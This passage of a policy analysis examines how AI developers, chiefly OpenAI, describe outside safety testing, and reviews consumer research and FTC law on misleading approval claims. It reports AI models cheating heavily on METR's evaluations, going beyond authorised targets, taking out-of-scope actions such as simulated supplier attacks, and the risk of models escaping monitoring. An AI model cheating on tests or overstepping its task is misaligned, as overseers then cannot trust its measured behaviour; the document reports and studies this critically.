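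The GPT-5.6 card also puts its worst news near the end. OpenAI opens the card with the "six most important things to know", one of which is that external testers used many approaches to find gaps. UK AISI's success in every round appears on page 77 of 80, just after two more reassuring results. In the first, OpenAI reduced the success rate of the best universal jailbreak its own automated search had found from 10% to 0% on a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI makes clear that the zero applies to that one attack, but someone skimming the page could take it as a score for the safeguards as a whole. In the second, four private organisations, which OpenAI doesn't name, tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI states that it had dealt with all of their findings before launch.

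The card doesn't disclose whether OpenAI paid any of the private testers or could review what they published, so a reader can't tell how free the testers were to criticise.

The five named testers also worked mainly on Sol, the most capable of the three models. OpenAI argues that its finding that Sol falls short of the most dangerous level also applies to the two smaller, cheaper models, Terra and Luna, because they are weaker at hacking. This is reasonable for dangerous abilities, but it wouldn't be for behaviour, since a weaker model can be easier to trick or less honest. A company that buys Luna and reads that UK AISI and Apollo "evaluated GPT-5.6" would have no outside evidence about the behaviour of the model it bought.

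### METR's report and OpenAI's summary of it

METR published its report on 26 June, when OpenAI began a limited preview of the models. Two weeks later, OpenAI summarised the report in one paragraph of the system card, labelled the paragraph as its own summary and linked to the report. Both are good practice, because readers can see who wrote the summary and check it against the original.

The summary includes the two most important findings, that the model cheated a lot and that this made the measurement unreliable. It leaves out METR's three estimates of the model's time horizon. That seems defensible, since METR didn't trust any of them and people tend to quote numbers from system cards without the caveats.

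Some smaller changes make the model look a little better. METR had found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, but OpenAI reported only an "unusually high" rate. OpenAI added that the cheating may come from better instruction-following and from training the model to be persistent. It says this is its own belief, and it may be right, but the explanation presents a fault as a side effect of two strengths, in a section headed as an external evaluation.

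OpenAI's summary also changes METR's reasoning slightly. METR concluded from benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI writes that METR made this judgement after considering other evaluation results and OpenAI's incident reports, but METR used the incident reports for a separate point, that OpenAI's monitoring was catching misbehaviour. The mistake doesn't obviously benefit OpenAI and looks like the result of condensing a report into a paragraph. However, the summary omits METR's warning that future models might learn to escape the monitoring.

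The largest omission in OpenAI's summary is the terms of METR's work. METR described the non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's review at the top of its post, before any finding. OpenAI's summary mentions neither these terms nor METR's warning against treating the work as formal oversight. A specialist who reads only the card therefore learns METR's favourable judgement but not that OpenAI could have blocked some unfavourable ones, a problem that one more sentence in the card would have fixed.

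### A new model under the same name

On 6 August, OpenAI changed the model that paying ChatGPT users get when they choose GPT-5.6 Sol. It tuned the new version for everyday conversation, with shorter answers and fewer factual mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the new version is available only in ordinary chats. The older one stayed in Codex, the company's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work, its tool for longer office tasks, so two models have shared the name GPT-5.6 Sol since then.

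OpenAI was open about this with specialists. In a new system card, also titled *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) but subtitled "August Updates", the company calls the two versions "July" and "August" throughout. It reports no outside test of the August version and doesn't claim that the earlier tests cover it.

METR's evaluation still applies to Codex and Work if the final checkpoint METR received in June is the model OpenAI sold in those products in July. These products matter most for METR's question because someone trying to automate AI research would use a coding tool rather than a chat window.

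For the August version, the evidence is indirect. OpenAI didn't run its tests of self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, because the new version had similar capabilities to the July one "across several intelligence evaluations" and the July one had fallen below the threshold for concern. The results it does report are mostly close:

| OpenAI's own test | July version | August version |
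|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved | 96.7% | 97.06% |
| Telling which designed proteins bind to a target | 7.6% | 5.27% |
| Designing DNA that binds strongly to given proteins | 13.7% | 12.55% |
| Safe responses to severe biological requests | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Safe responses to synthetic hacking requests | 99.8% | 98.2% |

The hacking score in the first row comes from a nearly finished checkpoint, not the exact model on sale. OpenAI discloses this and says it did no new training to improve hacking skills between the two.

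These figures make it likely that METR's conclusion about automated AI research also holds for the August version. They are much weaker evidence about METR's other main finding, the cheating. OpenAI retrained the model to change its behaviour, and such retraining can leave scores on ability tests almost unchanged. The August version might cheat either more or less than the July one, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a test that would show which.

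An ordinary user who pays for ChatGPT, sees "GPT-5.6 Sol" on the screen and searches for independent tests will find METR's report on a model of that name. They are unlikely to discover that the report covers a different model. OpenAI has said nothing false, and METR could not have known in June that the name would later be used for a second model. Including the month in the label, as the system card does, would prevent the mistake.

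The August card also makes clear that OpenAI itself ran a test it borrowed from SecureBio, a nonprofit. OpenAI tested the new version on 350 of SecureBio's virology questions, using SecureBio's preferred settings. The card names SecureBio several times, and a careless writer could easily have called the test a "SecureBio evaluation", but OpenAI writes that "we evaluate" the models on these questions.

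### Later models

OpenAI advertised its next flagship more boldly. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces it as the "world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" roughly means doing what people intend. As support, OpenAI describes a new test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in the product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the test compares two OpenAI models, so it can't show that Astra is more aligned than other developers' models.

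OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. The analyst firm Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that UK AISI found Astra still took actions outside its task in a minority of cases, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when the instructions made the limits explicit. The firm concluded that third-party testing added "texture rather than reassurance". OpenAI's 0% and UK AISI's minority of cases come from different tests of similar behaviour, so neither refutes the other. But a customer who sees the 0% beside the words "most aligned" gets a more favourable picture than one who also reads UK AISI's result.

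An outside test changed GPT-6.2 Astra, the product OpenAI released on 17 November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the nonprofit access on 26 October and received preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio had asked the model for help evading the screening that companies use to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. One version ran with its biological classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous content, turned off. It refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all.

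OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, even with the classifiers off. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary customers would already have been blocked. The update matters if an attacker gets past the classifiers, or if OpenAI turns them off for trusted users.

A developer could truthfully describe this episode as "SecureBio found that the model refused 100% of requests". Adding that SecureBio had first found a refusal rate of 2.1% would be more informative, since a buyer would then know that the safeguard was new and that an outsider had discovered it was missing. SecureBio's own account includes both figures, the versions, the dates and the fact that OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities. SecureBio also warns that its scores on the knowledge tests leave out refused questions, so they don't show how much help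 users of the finished product would get.

### "Shared with the government" and "approved by the government"

In its posts about GPT-5.6 and the system card's accounts of outside tests, OpenAI never claims that a government approved, certified or cleared the model. The card's sections on outside testing do not cover the US government's testing centre, although OpenAI has had an agreement with it since 2024.

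In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (June 2026), OpenAI said it had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI added that it didn't think this kind of process should become the norm, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them.

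Press coverage used stronger language than OpenAI did. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the US government had individually approved the names of roughly 20 partners. The headline of Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* implied that the wider release depended on official permission, though the article also quoted OpenAI's milder wording.

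"Approved" and "sign off" are the journalists' and analysts' words, and it would be unfair to count them as claims by OpenAI. The reports may still be accurate about what happened. The government may have gone through the list of names, and OpenAI may have been waiting for officials to agree. But approving a list of customers would be different from approving the model. An official who agrees to early access for 20 companies has made a judgement about those companies, and perhaps about the risk of a small release, but has not judged the model safe for everyone.

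OpenAI's wording is accurate as far as anyone can tell, but it is vague about the government's role. It is unclear from "shared" whether the government could have removed a name from the list, and showing officials the models' capabilities could mean a briefing or a full test. OpenAI wrote in June that the limited preview was the best route to a wider release within weeks, and the wider release came 13 days later. OpenAI's July post mentions the preview but doesn't explain how it ended. A reader who remembered the government's request could easily conclude that officials had looked at the model and been satisfied, but OpenAI never wrote that, and the public record doesn't show it.

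## Do people read "tested" as "approved", and do disclaimers correct them?

Researchers can measure whether readers draw conclusions that a company never wrote. They give groups of people different versions of a text and ask each group what it believes. Nobody seems to have done this with a sentence like "the UK AI Security Institute tested this model before release". The closest evidence is on drugs and dietary supplements, with some on certificates and labels for AI.

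### What people think official approval means

FDA approval means the agency has reviewed a drug's trials and decided that its benefits outweigh its harms for a particular use. It doesn't mean that the drug is better than older ones, or that anyone knows all of its serious side effects.

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed 2,944 US adults about FDA drug approval in 2011. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. The sample came from a national panel of about 30,000 households, so the figures are a fair guide to what Americans thought at the time. They don't measure how people interpret claims about tests, because the participants weren't given any to read.

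A single word can also inflate what people believe. Since 2012 the FDA has been able to call a drug a "breakthrough therapy" when preliminary evidence suggests that it improves on existing treatments, which may speed up its approval. In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues showed 597 people online one of five descriptions of the same lung cancer drug. AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015) reports that 11% of those who read only the facts rated the drug "very" or "completely" effective. Adding "breakthrough" raised this to 25%, and adding "promising", which has no official meaning, raised it to 23%. The share who thought the evidence strong rose from 43% to 63% with "breakthrough" and 59% with "promising".

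The participants came from a website for small paid tasks and were fairly young and well educated, so the percentages may not hold for the whole public. But the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, which is good evidence that the wording caused the differences between groups. "Promising" had almost as much effect as "breakthrough", which suggests that people responded to the ordinary meaning of the official term. "Validated" may work the same way. A test engineer uses it for a specific procedure, but a school that reads it in a scanner advertisement probably takes it to mean that the scanner works.

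Doctors should do better, because they prescribe approved drugs every day. Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues (2016), in *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards*, surveyed 692 US internists and specialists, 60% of those they contacted. Of these, 73% wrongly believed that approval typically means a drug is as effective as others for the same condition, and 70% that it requires a result both statistically significant and clinically important. Most did know that benefits should outweigh harms. Out of three questions on approval, specialists answered 1.2 correctly on average and internists 1.1. Two questions had two possible answers and one had four, so someone guessing at random would average

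$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac14=1.25$$

and do slightly better than the doctors. The doctors' errors were therefore not random, since most of them believed that approval guarantees more than it does.

*Physician perceptions of the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy designation* (Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues, 2022), a later survey, found that physicians were still more likely than not to misunderstand the term. In *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, some cancer patients correctly took approval to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, while others thought it meant that the drug "helps most people".

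These people all overestimated a real approval. The mistake that matters for AI is believing in an approval that never happened, and dietary supplements offer better evidence on that. US manufacturers can sell supplements without showing the FDA that they work. Yet *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, in Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter, describes a survey of 3,500 adults in which 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users agreed that a government agency must approve certain products, such as herbal and weight-loss ones, as effective before sale. The review *Dietary Supplement Intake, Adverse Effects, and Reasons for Use* covers a study of US service members in which 38% of supplement users thought the law required proof of safety.

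If people also assume that some agency must be checking AI models, a true statement that the government tested a model would fit that belief. Whether they do is unknown, but it would be easy to ask them.

### What a disclaimer changes

US law requires many supplements to carry a notice that the FDA has not evaluated the maker's claim and that the product isn't meant to treat any disease. An AI developer might add a similar notice to a launch post, saying that an institute tested the model but does not approve models.

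The notice doesn't seem to work. Mason, Scammon and Fang tested it in 2007 on two fictitious or unfamiliar supplements, with 78 people in one experiment and 199 in the other. *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) reports that people who saw the notice judged the products no differently from people who didn't. In the second experiment, the notice improved opinions among people who already used supplements. A warning that too high a dose may cause heart attack or stroke made the first product seem less safe, but also more effective.

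Experiments with 78 and 199 people could easily miss a small effect, but a later review of 11 studies, published in the journal Health Affairs, reached the same conclusion. Consumers either didn't notice the disclaimer or said it didn't change their view, and many still believed that the FDA had evaluated the product. According to the trade magazine MM+M, many dismissed the disclaimer as "a mandatory statement of liability protection".

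Other wording has worked better. In the Schwartz and Woloshin study, participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown only to lower cholesterol and one shown to reduce heart attacks. The second drug was chosen by 59% of people given no explanation and 71% of those who first read that lower cholesterol doesn't always lead to better health. For a pair of heartburn drugs, the sentence "It takes time to establish the safety of new drugs" raised the share choosing the older drug from 34% to 53%. Telling people directly which drug to ask for had no additional effect.

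These choices were hypothetical, as Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) notes, and people probably read a survey more carefully than they watch an advertisement. But other researchers got similar results. According to The Rheumatologist, 31% of participants in Krishnamurti's experiment who read "breakthrough" wrongly thought the drug was proven to save lives, compared with 10% to 16% of those told that continued approval may or does depend on further trials. Cherla, in work published by the London School of Economics, found that people's choices shifted by 14.6 percentage points once they learned that a drug's approval rested on an unvalidated, indirect measure of benefit.

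The explanations that worked described a gap in the evidence about the products, which readers can use directly. The supplement notice instead describes what a regulator did not do. To use it, readers must know what the FDA normally does, why it didn't do so here and what that implies for the product. In one experiment, people taught how the law regulates supplements rated them as less safe and less effective than a control group did, which fits this explanation.

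The strength of the wording matters too. The Tan Sheet's *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study* describes an FTC labelling study in which "strong" disclaimers could significantly change how much scientific proof people thought a health claim had. So the results for the supplement notice don't mean that every disclaimer fails.

Green and Armstrong overstate the evidence against government-mandated disclaimers. They reviewed 18 experiments, found no sign that consumers benefit from these disclaimers, and say that the messages increased confusion in every experiment. But in one experiment they describe, with 600 physicians and pharmacists, a notice that two similarly named drug companies were unconnected modestly reduced the share of wrong answers, from 58% to 46%.

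They also oppose such rules in principle and ran their experiment for a court case about one such rule. Florida required dentists who advertised a certain private qualification to include a notice that the state's dental board didn't recognise the body that issued it. Of the 112 people who saw the advertisement without the notice, 13% recommended a rival dentist who listed no such qualification. Of the 100 who saw it with the notice, 21% did. The eight-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly minus 2 to plus 18 points. Still, it suggests a risk that a badly written disclaimer about a tester could make readers ignore a good test.

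### Small print and vague praise

Readers can also infer a false claim from a vague but lawful one. Supplement makers may write that a product "supports heart health" but may not say that it prevents heart attacks. *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (Assadourian, Peterson and Navar, 2025) reports an experiment in which 4,403 US adults saw labels that differed only in such phrases. About 2,200 of them saw an invented supplement, Viadin H. When its label mentioned the heart, about 40% thought the product likely to reduce the risk of a heart attack, roughly twice the share who thought so when the label mentioned the brain.

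The researchers also tested a fish oil label with wording that the FDA had approved. The front said that fish oil "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease", and smaller type on the back called the research supportive but not conclusive. Among people who saw this label, 60.3% thought fish oil would probably lower the risk of a heart attack, compared with 53.9% of those who saw no health claim and 62.5% of those who saw "supports heart health". The approved wording therefore left people with almost the same belief as the vague slogan. Readers need more effort to find a caveat on page 77 of a system card than one on the back of a bottle.

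The study has limits. Participants were better educated than average, and about 80% took supplements. Some people also thought that Viadin H would prevent cancer, which no label suggested, so a few were probably clicking at random. The study measured beliefs rather than purchases, but belief is the right thing to measure for a question about misleading impressions, and consumer-protection law also judges advertisements by the impression they leave.

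### Labels and certificates on AI systems

An early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and found that a label raised trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people most liked the idea of an unbiased outside authority awarding such labels.

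Later experiments found much smaller effects. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine letting a financial adviser invest inherited money for them. Some had an AI adviser with no further information. Others read that a reliable agency had certified the AI for unbiased processes, or that a mathematical proof showed it would take their preferences into account. Another group had a certified human adviser. The certificate and the proof had almost no effect on trust. The proof may have led people to invest more, but according to the abstract, participants had €10,000 to invest and median investments were €50,000 and €65,000, so these figures need correcting before anyone relies on them.

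Their paper also cites an earlier study by Wischnewski and others (2024), which found no effect of AI certification labels. One explanation is that a label helps a system people distrust but adds little to one they already trust. In a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and others (2023), summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), general information about ethical AI also hardly changed citizens' trust in government AI projects. Their existing trust in government and their worries about privacy predicted that trust better.

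Warnings on AI run into a similar difficulty. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) divided 2,610 people among four versions of a chatbot that flattered its users. One version had no label, one merely said that it was AI, one disclosed the flattery, and one also described the effects of flattery. The researchers measured the differences using Cohen's $d$, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the spread of individual answers:

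$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{label}}-\bar{x}_{\text{no label}}}{s}$$

The largest effect of a label on trust was $d=-0.18$. If answers follow a bell curve, about 57% of people without that label trusted the chatbot more than the average person with it did, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The basic AI label made no detectable difference, and the warnings had little effect on how much people followed the chatbot's advice.

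These results are somewhat reassuring, because if a certificate from "a reliable agency" doesn't raise trust, perhaps a sentence about UK AISI or METR doesn't either. But Tausch and colleagues used a fictional, unnamed agency, and people may react differently to their own government. A trust rating also doesn't measure what someone believes about a test. A person may be no more willing to use a chatbot after reading that a government institute tested it, and still be sure that the government would have stopped its release if it were dangerous. That belief could affect whether they support new safety laws, even if it never changes what they buy.

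### Buyers, investors and legislators

Few consumers open a system card. Its main readers include companies choosing a model, investors and legislators' staff, and none of these experiments recruited them. The closest substitute is the survey of doctors, which also tested how expert readers respond to a caveat. Kesselheim and his colleagues randomly gave the doctors one of four versions of an FDA press release about an invented lung cancer drug, approved because it shrank tumours.

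| Version of the press release | Agreed that the drug improves survival | Agreed that there is strong evidence of benefit | Would suggest it to patients with late-stage lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts alone | 64% | 61% | 93% |
| With "breakthrough" | 63% | 59% | 93% |
| With "breakthrough" and the speed of the review | 60% | 55% | 89% |
| With "breakthrough" and a warning that the effect on survival was unknown | 50% | 48% | 89% |

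Adding "breakthrough" to the facts didn't impress the doctors, unlike the members of the public in Krishnamurti's experiment. The warning lowered false beliefs by about 14 points, but half of the doctors who were told that the drug's effect on survival was unknown still agreed that it improved survival. The warning hardly changed what they would suggest to patients (last column). This is weak evidence that they ignored it, because keeping the same suggestion may be reasonable for people with late-stage cancer and few options.

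The same survey asked doctors which of two drugs they would try first. One was described as "an FDA-designated breakthrough drug". The other was described as having promising early results but no proven effect on survival or symptoms. Both met the legal definition of a breakthrough, and 94% chose the first. The researchers attributed this to the label, but only the second description included a caveat, which could explain much of the difference. In either case, few doctors chose the drug whose limits were disclosed. A developer that reports how testers broke its safeguards could similarly lose customers to a rival that writes only "independently tested".

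Unlike the doctors in this survey, company buyers can ask a developer for the tester's full report, run their own tests and spend weeks on the decision. But the school districts that bought Evolv's scanners were also institutions spending public money, and an offer to show the full report, like Evolv's, only helps buyers who suspect that the public version is incomplete. Investors and legislators' staff usually have less access than a large customer and less time per document, so there is little reason to expect them to do better. METR's correction in 2024 is direct evidence that some people mistook its work for an audit, but it doesn't show how many did or who they were.

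An experiment on AI launch posts would be cheap. Researchers could show company buyers or legislative staff one of three posts: one that doesn't mention a test, one that names a government institute as a tester, and one that also gives the institute's main finding. They could then ask whether the institute judged the model safe and whether it could have stopped the release. For their study, Assadourian and colleagues calculated that 388 people per label would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. At that size, three versions would take about 1,160 readers, fewer than half as many as the study of flattering chatbots recruited.

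## What can general law against deceptive advertising do?

No federal statute deals specifically with how AI developers describe outside tests, although California has its own AI law. A federal case would therefore probably rest on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's cases enforcing that ban often depend on what readers take an advertisement to mean, so an experiment on how readers understand launch posts would be useful to lawyers as well as researchers.

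### The FTC's test for deception

Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a company's representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company misled anyone or meant to.

Suppose the developer of Corvid 2, the invented model from the earlier example, writes "Tested by CAISSI before release" in its launch post. The centre did test the model, but only for hacking ability. The line's only express claim is true, so a case against the developer would depend on an implied claim, such as that the centre found the model safe or allowed its release.

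The FTC can often work out an implied claim from the advertisement itself by looking at the whole document, the nature of the claim and which phrases appear next to each other. For example, a Listerine label had "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a phrase about colds and sore throats, and the FTC concluded that the label implied Listerine could prevent or cure them. If the line in the Corvid 2 post appeared under the heading "Safe for your business" and next to a government logo, the FTC could reason the same way.

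If a developer said only "tested by CAISSI", the FTC would probably need outside evidence, such as a survey, of what buyers take that to mean. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its staff hadn't shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. Nobody has shown what buyers assume about "tested by CAISSI", so the experiment would be useful.

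A company isn't responsible for every misreading of its claims. The FTC's example is a person who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But the misreading doesn't have to be the most common one. A practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", and a seller whose words have two reasonable meanings is liable for the false one. Nearly half of the adults in the supplement survey believed that a government agency must approve certain products before sale. If even a quarter of readers took "tested by CAISI" to mean that CAISI had cleared the model, the developer would struggle to argue that their reading was unreasonable.

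The FTC also judges an advertisement by how its intended audience would understand it. It considers what doctors know when it evaluates a drug advertisement aimed at them, so it would judge a system card written for security engineers more leniently than a post for the public. This may be too generous to the developer, since many doctors in the surveys overestimated what FDA approval means.

A caveat elsewhere doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline. Litton, a maker of microwave ovens, advertised a survey of service technicians and disclosed only in fine print that they all worked for agencies authorised by Litton. The FTC ruled that this wasn't enough. It reached the opposite conclusion about a contest advertisement, because nobody could enter without reading the text that explained the headline. A customer can buy access to an AI model without opening its system card, so the Litton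 case is the closer comparison. If a misleading claim led to the first contact, a seller can break the law even when the buyer learns the truth before paying.

Materiality would be easier to prove for some claims than for others. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. It also notes that another agency's finding about a product may be material, citing a 1970s case about a chain of weight-loss clinics. The clinics had not told customers that their treatment used injections of a drug the FDA had not approved for weight loss. The FTC found this deceptive, and a federal appeals court agreed. The case is unusually close to the AI problem because the clinics' fault was failing to disclose that they lacked an approval.

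For implied claims, though, the FTC takes special care to establish materiality, and a company may offer evidence against it. A developer could cite the experiment by Tausch and colleagues in which a certificate hardly changed people's trust in an AI financial adviser. The FTC could reply that companies don't usually advertise things they think customers don't care about, an argument it takes from the Supreme Court. I expect that reply would work for a claim in the first line of a launch post.

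The same reply would be weaker for a sentence deep inside a system card, which few customers read before buying. But an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before making it, and a company that claims a test proved something needs a test that did prove it. The FTC can demand that evidence, including test reports that outsiders can't see. This would be especially useful for CAISI's unpublished work, at least where the results aren't classified.

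### Endorsements, seals and paid ties

The FTC publishes guides on how it applies the ban to particular kinds of advertising. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects someone else's opinions, beliefs, findings or experience. An organisation's name or seal can count as an endorsement. A launch post that reports METR's findings therefore probably contains an endorsement in the FTC's sense, even though METR recommends nothing. Similarly, a film critic's review becomes an endorsement only when the producer puts an excerpt in an advertisement.

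An advertiser may not distort an endorser's opinion by rewording it or quoting it out of context. If the product changes materially, the advertiser needs good reason to believe that the endorser still holds that opinion. In the FTC's example, a paint maker that reformulates a paint praised by a building contractor has to ask the contractor before using the praise again. The contractor's old social media post may stay up if its date is clear. By that logic, OpenAI can leave METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol where it is, but would need to ask METR before using it to promote the August version.

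An expert endorser must also have examined the product as thoroughly as such an expert normally would to support the conclusion. The FTC gives the example of a car-parts maker that advertises approval by the "American Institute of Science". Readers would infer that a genuine, independent laboratory had tested the parts. If a car-parts company had set up the institute, the claim would be deceptive. It could also be deceptive if the institute was real but had done no valid tests, or if its results didn't support the ad's message. So a developer that described a week of hacking tests as "judged safe by experts" would have trouble defending the claim, even if the experts were excellent.

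In another example, a drug company shows its expert, a dermatologist, a sound study of its acne treatment but withholds a larger one that found no significant benefit. The dermatologist then calls the treatment "clinically proven". The company is liable, but the dermatologist isn't, because they had no reason to know about the larger study. AI evaluators depend on developers in a similar way. METR, for example, relied on OpenAI for the benchmark scores behind its judgement on automated AI research. There is no sign that OpenAI withheld anything, but a developer that did so could not escape liability by pointing to the evaluator's reputation.

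The advertiser must also disclose ties that could affect how much weight readers give the endorsement, if a significant minority of readers wouldn't expect them. The FTC lists payment, business relationships and early access to a product as possible ties. Readers would expect someone who tests a model before release to have early access, but they probably wouldn't expect the developer's lawyers to have a right to approve the tester's report. The FTC has no example about such a right, but the right seems at least as important as a free sample. The disclosure has to be hard to miss, so it can't be behind a link if readers can see the endorsement without clicking.

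The FTC has separate guides for environmental claims, the Green Guides. Their section *Certifications and seals of approval* includes several examples that would apply to AI almost unchanged.

| The FTC's example | The FTC's view | A similar claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A lighting company's sales brochure shows the seal of an association that it belongs to, but the association never evaluated the lighting | Deceptive unless the brochure explains that the seal shows only membership | A developer cites its testing agreement with CAISSI when launching a model that the centre never tested |
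| A product has a seal reading "EarthSmart", and the certifier checked only its chemical emissions | Deceptive unless the label limits the claim to emissions | A developer writes "independently tested for safety" after a test of hacking ability |
| A package reads "Certified Non-Toxic", and industry members can veto changes to the certifier's standards | Deceptive, because readers will think the certifier is independent | A developer calls a tester independent while holding a veto over the tester's conclusions |
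| A paper company pays a certifier a reasonable fee | Not deceptive, because buyers expect companies to pay for certification | A developer pays a testing firm its normal fee |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the Endorsement Guides. Under the Guides, a drug company that pays a substantial share of an outside laboratory's research costs has to disclose this when it advertises the findings, even if the laboratory designed and ran the study. The two cases probably differ because a certifier applies the same standard to everyone who pays, whereas a sponsor chooses the research topic. Current AI evaluations look more like sponsored research, because developers negotiate the scope and there is usually no published standard to pass. A developer that pays for an evaluation should therefore assume it has to disclose the payment.

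Neither the Endorsement Guides nor the Green Guides are binding by themselves. The FTC explains that the Endorsement Guides are not regulations, but a company that ignores them may face an investigation and a lawsuit. In a lawsuit, the FTC would have to prove deception under section 5. The Green Guides cover only environmental marketing, so for AI they are only evidence of how the FTC thinks about seals.

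### The rule on impersonating the government

In 2024 the FTC adopted a binding rule aimed mainly at scammers who pretend to be tax officials or well-known companies, but its wording is broader. According to the FTC's summary, a company breaks the rule if it materially misrepresents "affiliation with, including endorsement or sponsorship by" a government entity. A parallel clause covers false claims of endorsement by a business. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) counts nonprofits as businesses for this purpose, partly because commenters had warned that scammers exploit nonprofits' awards and seals of approval. The rule therefore covers false claims of endorsement by METR, but its application to UK AISI is less clear because its definition of government mentions federal, state, local and tribal bodies but not foreign ones.

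The rule appeals to the FTC mainly because the agency can seek both refunds for customers and civil penalties from a company that breaks it. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation. By contrast, the FTC could not make Evolv pay for its past claims.

"CAISSI-approved" would be a fairly easy case, since the centre does not approve anything and the FTC has said that, in its experience, claims of government endorsement are material to consumers. "Tested by CAISSI" would be much harder. The rule covers implied claims, but the FTC would have to show that the phrase implied endorsement. For civil penalties, it would also have to show that the developer knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that its conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. A developer whose statement was true could reasonably deny this, though its position would be weaker if the centre had already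 written to complain.

Some commenters worried that the rule could punish harmless acts like wearing an official's costume to a Halloween party. In response, the FTC limited it to material misrepresentations in commerce, matching the scope of the FTC Act. This protects parody and political speech, but it also means that the rule adds stronger remedies to section 5 without covering any new kinds of claim.

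### Tesla and the government's crash tests

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crash-tests new cars and rates them from one to five stars. On 7 October 2018 Tesla published a blog post claiming that its Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car the agency had ever tested. The car had earned five stars in every category, and Tesla used the agency's own data to compare it with other cars.

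NHTSA replied publicly two days later, without naming Tesla, that it does not distinguish between cars beyond the five-star rating, so there is no "safest" vehicle among five-star cars. On 17 October its chief counsel, Jonathan Morrison, sent Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, a cease-and-desist letter. According to CBS News' *Feds Demanded Tesla To Stop Claiming Model 3 Safest Vehicle Ever Tested* (2019), Morrison wrote that it was "impossible to say" from the results whether the Model 3 was safer than other five-star cars. He also referred the matter to the FTC.

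Part of the objection was about physics. NHTSA's guidelines on advertising, as The Drive reported, warn against comparing cars whose weights differ by more than 250 pounds. In the frontal test a car hits a fixed barrier, which is roughly like hitting an identical car head-on. On the road, cars also hit heavier and lighter ones. If a car of mass $m_1$ collides head-on with one of mass $m_2$ and they stick together, the first car's speed changes by

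$$\Delta v_1=\frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v$$

where $v$ is the speed at which they approach each other. A 3,500-pound car that meets a 4,500-pound one takes 56% of the total change in speed, and the heavier car takes 44%. The people in the lighter car can therefore be worse off even if it did better against the barrier. An AI developer that ranked its model against others using scores from an official test could make a similar mistake, if the models had different tools or computing budgets.

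Tesla's deputy general counsel, Al Prescott, replied on 31 October that its statements were "neither untrue nor misleading". He argued that 40% of cars now had five stars, so buyers needed help telling those cars apart. This is a fair point about the rating system, and Tesla's figures may have been correct. The dispute was about whether an advertiser may use an official test to reach a conclusion that the tester declined to draw.

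Tesla had done this once before, in 2013, when it advertised that its Model S scored the equivalent of 5.4 stars. NHTSA responded by tightening its guidelines and threatening to warn buyers and remove companies from the ratings programme if they broke them (Claims Journal, 2013). Morrison reminded Musk of this history in his letter and wrote that Tesla's conduct might confuse consumers and give it "an unfair market advantage" (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

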